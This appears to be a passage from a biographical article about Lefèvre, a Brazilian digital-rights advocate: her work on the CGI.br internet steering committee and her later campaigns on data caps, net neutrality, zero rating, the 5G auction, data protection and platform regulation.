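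Lefèvre was open to some savings, and at the same meeting she questioned Brazil's contribution to the secretariat that serves governments at ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide. Brazil had been paying €200,000 a year, and she recalled that the committee had approved this on condition that other countries would take turns paying. The foreign ministry's representative had suggested €50,000 for 2017, and the committee approved €25,000.

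The new travel rules required councillors to justify each foreign trip in writing. Lefèvre had insisted that Martinhão be able to refuse a request only by bringing it to the full committee, and the rules included this safeguard. In November 2018 she was a delegate to the Internet Governance Forum in Paris, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy.

### The 2017 consultation on the committee's future

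On 8 August 2017 the science and communications ministry opened a thirty-day public consultation on CGI.br's powers, membership and elections. Miriam Wimmer, speaking for the ministry at the hearing in November, said the 2003 decree predated many of the technologies and business models then in use. She said the ministry had asked open questions, had no proposal of its own, and wanted to keep government in a minority on the committee.

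Third-sector organisations distrusted the process because the government had started it alone. Renata Mielli, of the media-reform group Barão de Itararé, called the move unilateral and asked for a second consultation on the text of any new decree. Carlos Afonso, a former third-sector councillor, wanted internet services to stay outside telecommunications law and warned against following the United States, where the rules changed with each government. Both wanted CGI.br to keep all its powers.

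The telecommunications companies wanted the committee only to advise. Their federation, Febratel, opposed giving it any power to inspect or regulate. SindiTelebrasil said that a specific state agency should do both and might also take over the .br registry, and that CGI.br should refrain from political positions. Oi went further and asked for a single regulator for telecommunications and online services. It argued that a rule for one industry can impose costs on the other, and that only a regulator responsible for both will take those costs into account. That is a reasonable case for coordination, but Oi's proposal would also have put its online competitors, such as messaging apps, under the same regulator as Oi.

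CGI.br began its own consultation after the ministry's had closed, and had until 15 December to report. By then the sectors agreed on more than the hearing had suggested. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 15 de dezembro de 2017* (2017) reproduces two proposals, one from the third sector and academics and one from business. Both kept the committee's powers and the current terms of office, and added a council for each sector between the committee and the public. The remaining dispute was over whether the sectors should have equal numbers of seats.

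| Group | Seats under the 2003 decree | Seats proposed by the third sector and academics |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 9 | 5 |
| Business | 4 | 5 |
| Third sector | 4 | 5 |
| Academic community | 3 | 5 |
| Recognised expert | 1 | 0 |
| President of NIC.br | 0 | 1 |

The business proposal left the numbers open. Parajo favoured equal seats, but Levy and Henrique Faulhaber, who represented the computer and software industry, disagreed. Equal seats would have taken the third sector and academics together from seven votes to ten, and given business only one more. Marcos Dantas, an academic member, called equality non-negotiable.

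Lefèvre suggested sending the ministry a letter that set out the common ground and the one point in dispute, with each sector's own document attached. The committee decided to send a letter with three separate documents and the full report of the consultation. The government members did not sign, saying they could not submit recommendations to their own superiors.

None of the structural proposals had taken effect by the next election. The 2020 rules were still based on the 2003 decree and its division of seats, with no sector councils. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 24 de abril de 2026* (2026) lists attendees in the same groups, with Getschko again as the recognised expert.

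### The electoral court's council on fake news

The meeting of 15 December 2017 also dealt with a decision Martinhão had taken alone, to have CGI.br join an advisory council on the internet and elections that the Superior Electoral Court was setting up. The court's president, Gilmar Mendes, had invited CGI.br, and Martinhão accepted on the spot after consulting the councillors who were present.

Lefèvre agreed that CGI.br should work on disinformation but opposed the way it had joined the council. The committee's rules let the coordinator act alone only in urgent matters, and a majority must then ratify the decision. She saw no urgency, since the committee had already planned its own seminar on the subject. She also thought the council's focus on fake news was too narrow and feared for freedom of expression in a polarised election. She thought CGI.br could contribute without serving on a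 council with the army and ABIN, the federal intelligence agency.

Martinhão considered the invitation prestigious and relied on the coordinator's power to represent the committee. The fullest reply came from Tavares, a third-sector member who represented the online-safety organisation SaferNet on the new council. He said the council would write a manual for judges with or without CGI.br, and had already discussed widening its remit and membership. The defence ministry's representative added that the military would provide only logistical support.

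The minutes record neither a vote to ratify Martinhão's decision nor a decision to withdraw. The committee set up a working group on elections and the internet with two members from each sector. Tavares and Henriques took the third-sector places.

### Election rules and the last year on the committee

In 2019, while discussing rules for choosing its next members, the committee considered limiting councillors to a single re-election. Lefèvre said her platform had included a two-term limit since the first election she contested. Martinhão liked the idea but wanted a legal opinion from the attorney general's office, because the 2003 decree sets no such limit. Parajo suggested dropping the proposal to avoid delay, and Lefèvre agreed. The 2020 rules contain no term limit. Lefèvre left after two terms. Henriques, who had served on the committee before she joined, began another term.

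She also asked for the sectors to have places on the electoral commission, but Martinhão asked the councillors not to make changes so late. Four of the seven commissioners in 2020 came from government, and the others were Getschko and two NIC.br staff. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 03 de Abril de 2020* (2020) records that Lefèvre raised the issue again, arguing that officials should not dominate an election for civil society's representatives. She said that a member from each sector could have settled disputes faster, and that waiting for a ministerial order had delayed the start of the election until a bad time of year.

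The dispute she had in mind was about access to documents. SaferNet had asked to see the papers of the 163 approved organisations and received about 20,000 pages five days before the deadline for appeals. Alexander Castro, who represented the telecommunications companies, saw no breach of the rules. The full committee then spent three days on appeals, upholding the commission in 22 cases and overruling it in six. The six reversals show that the commission made mistakes, but they do not show that its government majority caused them. Lefèvre had no vote on the third-sector cases because councillors could not judge appeals from their own sector.

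Lefèvre had little success with three other matters in this period. In August 2019 she backed a NIC.br plan for a national forum, a publication and indicators on artificial intelligence, saying AI would become ever more closely tied to the internet. Castro would not support the plan without knowing whether it would lead to regulation, and the committee sent it back for revision. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Intervozes, a non-profit that campaigns for the right to communication, wanted Anatel to suspend data caps for 90 days, and Lefèvre asked CGI.br to support its request. She also wanted a statement on a bill, due for a Senate vote that day, to delay Brazil's data protection law. The committee moved on to the next item without acting on either request.

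## Intervozes, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and Diracom: internet access, platforms and AI

In April 2020, Lefèvre brought CGI.br a request from Intervozes to suspend data caps. She sat on Intervozes' council while serving on the committee. After her term ended, she kept working on internet access through Intervozes, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) and the non-profit Diracom. She argues that cheap mobile plans limit poorer Brazilians to a few apps instead of the full internet, and that the Marco Civil already forbids this. In 2017, the communications ministry and Anatel both interpreted the law differently.

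### The organisations and Lefèvre's roles

A Heinrich Böll Foundation profile of Lefèvre from her CGI.br years lists her as a council member of Intervozes, whose full name is Coletivo Brasil de Comunicação Social.

CDR grew out of the campaign for the Marco Civil. In *12º IGF 2017*, Lefèvre Guimarães says it began in June 2015 and describes it as a collective of consumer, communication and fundamental-rights organisations, activists and academics. It had 56 member organisations in 2023 and 43 in July 2026. In a paper for the competition authority, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) listed its main themes as internet access, freedom of expression, privacy and data protection, including the regulation of platforms.

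Diracom stands for Direito à Comunicação e à Democracia. Lefèvre signed an opinion article as a member in October 2022.

Her affiliations overlapped. At a conference in Brasília in May 2017 she represented both CDR and PROTESTE, and in November 2021 she gave an interview as a member of Intervozes and CDR. Her latest known affiliation is with Instituto Nupef, one of the organisations she represented in the case over reversible assets. She signed a letter for a CDR working group as a Nupef council member in April 2024.

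### Data caps and the neutrality rule

Network neutrality is the principle that network operators should treat all traffic equally. Zero rating means not counting the traffic of selected apps against a customer's data allowance. Lefèvre objects mostly to what happens when the allowance runs out. On many prepaid plans, the operator then blocks everything except those apps, usually Facebook and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta.

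Suppose a customer has used up her 2 GB data allowance by the 18th of the month. When a cousin sends her a news story on WhatsApp, the message arrives but the link to the newspaper does not open, although both would reach her phone through the same antenna.

After the 5G auction in November 2021, Lefèvre told Brasil de Fato that the average data allowance was under 2 GB a month, too little for two hours of online lessons. She did not think access to two apps counted as internet access. She preferred to judge plans by "meaningful connectivity", which covers what people can do with a connection as well as whether they have one.

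Lefèvre has put the average allowance at 1 GB, just under 2 GB and 3 GB at different times in 2021 and 2022, and the number of people affected at between 70 and 80 million. The estimate of people affected is based on CGI.br's surveys, which sort households into classes from A, the richest, to E. About 90 per cent of internet users in classes D and E go online only by mobile, and she has given figures of 58 and 65 per cent for class C. But people who have only a phone may still use Wi-Fi at home, so the number who lose most of the internet each month is probably smaller than the number of phone-only users.

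Lefèvre's fullest legal argument is in *Planos ilegais de acesso a Internet* (2024), a Coalizão Direitos na Rede letter that she signed, addressed to the Ministry of Justice and dated 5 April 2024. Article 9 of the Marco Civil requires operators to treat all data packets equally, whatever their content, origin, destination, service, terminal or application. The law allows exceptions only for emergency services and for technical requirements essential to the service. Under a 2016 decree, these technical requirements include restricting spam, defending a network against attack and rerouting traffic around exceptional congestion. A commercial deal with Meta does not fit either exception.

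The letter also relies on article 7, which forbids operators from cutting off a customer's internet connection except for non-payment. The organisations read it together with article 22 of the Consumer Defence Code, the rule on continuous service that Lefèvre had used against the telephone companies in 2012.

An operator could comply with article 9 by blocking WhatsApp along with everything else, which would leave the customer worse off. Article 7 would keep the whole connection open, but it is easier to dispute, because an operator can argue that a customer who bought 2 GB and received 2 GB has had the full service without interruption. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's campaign sheet *Acesse os fatos* (2023) cites Europe as an example of what might replace the caps. Operators there often sell unlimited plans subject to a "fair use" limit.

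### What operators and regulators answer

Federal prosecutors had already brought a case over zero rating against TIM, Oi, Claro and Vivo before the competition authority, CADE. They argued that the companies' deals with selected apps harmed net neutrality, competition, innovation and political participation. Diógenes and Costa (2023) set out the replies in *A aplicação do modelo de exceção a práticas discriminatórias de tráfego*.

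The operators said the prosecutors had no empirical evidence of harm. They had no exclusive contracts with the apps and were not vertically integrated with them. They wanted CADE to judge each plan by its effects. The communications ministry argued that neutrality governs how traffic moves through a network and leaves companies free to choose their business models. The 2016 decree bans agreements that give packets priority for commercial reasons, but the ministry read this as a ban on "fast lanes", where one app's data travels faster than another's. Anatel largely agreed and stressed the benefits of zero rating.

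CADE closed the case in 2017. It found no breach of competition law and rejected the consumer-rights objections, but said it had no power to decide whether the operators had broken the neutrality rule. PROTESTE, which CADE had consulted, cited consumers' freedom of choice and the ban on tied sales, but accepted that zero rating was not harmful in itself.

Pereira Neto, Lemos, Adami and colleagues (2019), in *A compatibilidade da prática de zero-rating com a previsão de neutralidade*, similarly argued that the neutrality rule does not cover commercial agreements. One of them had represented the operators in the CADE case. Diógenes and Costa answer that the Marco Civil protects new business models only where they do not conflict with its other principles, including neutrality. They also point out that the decree mentions neither fast lanes nor zero rating. Its conditions are an agreement, priority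 for some packets and a commercial reason, and zero rating can meet all three.

The ministry's distinction between traffic and business models makes sense while the customer still has data left, because every site loads as usual and only the charge differs. Once the data runs out, the operator delivers packets from some apps and blocks those from others, which looks much more like the discrimination article 9 describes. Lefèvre's argument is therefore stronger against selective blocking than against zero rating in general.

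There is less evidence about the effects of zero rating. Diógenes and Costa found a shortage of empirical studies, and one they cite, on Chile, Slovenia and the Netherlands, found no harm. This evidence matters more if regulators must judge plans case by case, as CADE did, than if the Marco Civil bans commercial discrimination in advance, which is how Diógenes and Costa read it.

### The complaint to the Ministry of Justice

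On 4 January 2023, three days after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office as president, Lefèvre and others gave the new government a complaint about the plans. Lula had said during the campaign that he would work to end data caps. According to Brasil de Fato, Idec, Intervozes and four other organisations signed the complaint, and Lefèvre spoke for CDR. They wanted the government to stop operators from cutting off customers who had used up their data.

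The organisations accepted that zero rating could serve the public interest, for example if visits to public-service sites did not count against the data allowance. This is sensible policy but hard to reconcile with their reading of article 9. If the article forbids distinctions between apps, an operator cannot favour a government site any more than it can favour Facebook, unless an exception applies, such as the one for emergencies.

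The case was still open in April 2024, when the working group wrote to the ministry's new secretary for digital rights and asked for a meeting. The 2016 decree lets any interested party request an investigation and divides enforcement between Anatel, the national consumer secretariat and the competition authorities. In its letter, the working group also cited market power, noting that Vivo, TIM and Claro held 80 per cent of the mobile data market and that their partner Meta dominated social networks.

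The organisations also relied on European law. In September 2020, in a case similar to Brazil's, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a Hungarian operator that kept chosen apps running after customers used up their data but blocked or slowed everything else. The letter overstated the ruling by presenting it as a ban on zero rating, though it acknowledged that European regulators did not consider every form of the practice illegal. At the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva in 2017, Lefèvre had heard a European representative report that only four of 28 national regulators saw no problem with zero rating.

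There is no known decision on the complaint. A bill before the Senado Federal (2023) would amend the Marco Civil to ban capped mobile plans, but in March 2026 it was still with its rapporteur.

### Scarce infrastructure and the 5G auction

Lefèvre has also said that Brazilians should talk more about access and less about zero rating. She argued at a 2021 workshop that operators were profiting from a shortage of infrastructure, according to Azevedo's *Retrospectiva de 5 anos de regulamentação da neutralidade de rede no Brasil*. On this view, data caps ration a network that is too small, and free WhatsApp is attractive only because everything else is rationed.

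She again cited the number of users per antenna as evidence, giving an average of 3,500 in São Paulo and up to 18,000 in the outskirts, against a recommended 1,500. At the workshop she attributed the recommendation to Abrintel, a telecommunications infrastructure association, but in the 5G interview she attributed it to the International Telecommunication Union. In 2018 her benchmark had been 1,000. The contrast between the centre and the outskirts does not depend on which benchmark is right.

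Speakers at the workshop agreed on a good deal. Rosauro Baretta, a business member of CGI.br, said that more than 20,000 companies offered fixed broadband but only four competed in mobile, and soon there might be three. Tais Niffinegger of Anatel accepted that infrastructure was a bottleneck and that the enforcement bodies needed to coordinate better. But she credited the decree with improving access by limiting zero rating, which is hard to reconcile with Anatel's defence of the practice in 2017.

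Niffinegger also said that Anatel was getting good results by replacing fines with agreements in which operators promised to correct their conduct. The TCU had criticised a similar practice in its 2016 audit.

Marcos Urupá, a researcher at the University of Brasília, asked Anatel whether operators gave customers any tool for checking that the operators were not favouring certain apps. Anatel answered that no law or regulation required one. Lefèvre objected that article 7 of the decree explicitly requires operators to tell customers how they manage traffic. Both statements can be true, because an operator may publish its practices without giving customers a way to test them.

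Azevedo reports that the third sector and academics agreed that enforcement lacked transparency. The two were not entirely independent, since Urupá also signed a separate request, as executive coordinator of Intervozes, for the authorities to enforce the neutrality rule.

Lefèvre considered the 5G auction of 4 November 2021 a missed chance to build more network infrastructure. Anatel sold twenty-year rights to radio frequencies, and Vivo, TIM and Claro won the main national blocks. She welcomed the regional newcomers and a company that had bought a national band suited to 4G and planned to sell capacity wholesale. She hoped this company would supply small providers, but expected the three large operators to keep control of the market.

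She objected mainly that Anatel had asked for too little in return. She expected 5G to serve mostly industry, agribusiness and telemedicine at first, while poorer users still needed better 4G. The 4G obligations ran until 2029 and, by her account, covered only minimal infrastructure, leaving other companies to invest in the antennas that would serve the public. She would have required public Wi-Fi points, clear rules on sharing infrastructure, and rights for other companies to use frequencies that the winners left idle.

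She still called the auction's commitments to expand infrastructure and connect schools relevant, and wanted Anatel and the TCU to enforce them. She also looked to FUST, the fund for universal telecommunications service, after Congress made its money easier to use for internet access. At the workshop she said less than 5 per cent of the fund had gone into expanding access.

### Personal data and platforms

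Lefèvre campaigned for a general data-protection law before Brazil had one. Brasil de Fato reported that, at the Brasília conference in May 2017, she named the lack of such a law as one of the main threats to online privacy. She also criticised Facebook for using algorithms to choose the news people saw. She said these algorithms, combined with the personal data that companies collected, placed people in bubbles and narrowed both what they read and whom they could reach.

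She argued for a law in more detail in Geneva that December, speaking for CDR. The Marco Civil set out principles on personal data but was too general to govern how companies and governments collected and used it. Companies were pressing for weaker standards or no change, and the public was hard to mobilise because people believed the services were free and privacy was already lost. Eight Latin American countries had such laws. CDR had launched a campaign called "You Are Your Data" that October, and Lefèvre asked the international community to support it. She warned that parties might misuse personal data in the 2018 elections.

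Congress passed the data-protection law in 2018. Lefèvre wrote in her report from Geneva that speakers from Argentina, Colombia and Chile, which already had such laws, said enforcement suffered because their countries lacked an authority to guarantee the rights.

### Elections and disinformation

Lefèvre later combined the arguments about access and platforms in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato (2022), published between the two rounds of that year's elections. She wrote that disinformation reached voters through Facebook and WhatsApp, and that millions of them could open nothing else once their data ran out, so they received false claims but could not check them on other sites. She thought this helped explain the far right's advance in 2018 and 2022, along with other causes, including government spending before the vote, conservative beliefs and the political power of some churches.

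People who cannot open a link plausibly find it harder to check a story, but the research Lefèvre cites does not show how much this affected the elections. In one survey, 33 per cent of people preferred Facebook for political information online, 16 per cent Instagram and 10 per cent WhatsApp, but the article does not compare people with capped and uncapped plans. Another study, by a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that YouTube's recommendations favoured videos supporting Jair Bolsonaro. YouTube is not one of the apps that stay open when the data runs out, but Lefèvre says people cut clips from such videos and circulate them on WhatsApp.

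She proposed four remedies: enforcing net neutrality, making internet access universal, regulating how platforms' algorithms manage the flow of information, and revising the rules on boosted election posts. She supported PL 2630, a platform regulation bill, for the third. The fourth addressed Brazil's 2017 electoral reform, which let campaigns pay for boosted posts but kept the ban on other paid election advertising online. She objected that the reform had steered paid political advertising to the largest platforms. Campaigns could buy from any platform that sold boosting, but had every reason to choose the few that reached the most voters.

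She supported regulating algorithms, but did not necessarily want platforms to remove more content. In her Geneva report she had noted that several Brazilian bills would criminalise free expression and change article 19 of the Marco Civil to allow content to be removed without a court order. Her wording suggests that she opposed them. Massaro and Reis explain in *From Shield to Scrutiny* (2025) that, with two exceptions, article 19 protected platforms from liability for users' posts unless they ignored a specific court order. The Supreme Court held the article partly unconstitutional by eight votes to three on 26 June 2025, according to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court Modifies the Internet Civil Framework and Expands Platform Liability*.

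### Artificial intelligence

Lefèvre's known comments on AI are few and grew out of her work on personal data. In Geneva in 2017, she listed algorithmic discrimination among the harms that people did not understand when they accepted free services. In a 2018 forum report, she criticised the use of AI on personal data without rules on ethics, discrimination and the manipulation of behaviour. In 2019, she backed NIC.br's plan for work on AI.

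Brazil's general AI bill, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), passed the Senate and went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. Lefèvre has no known public position on the bill or on the Supreme Court's ruling.
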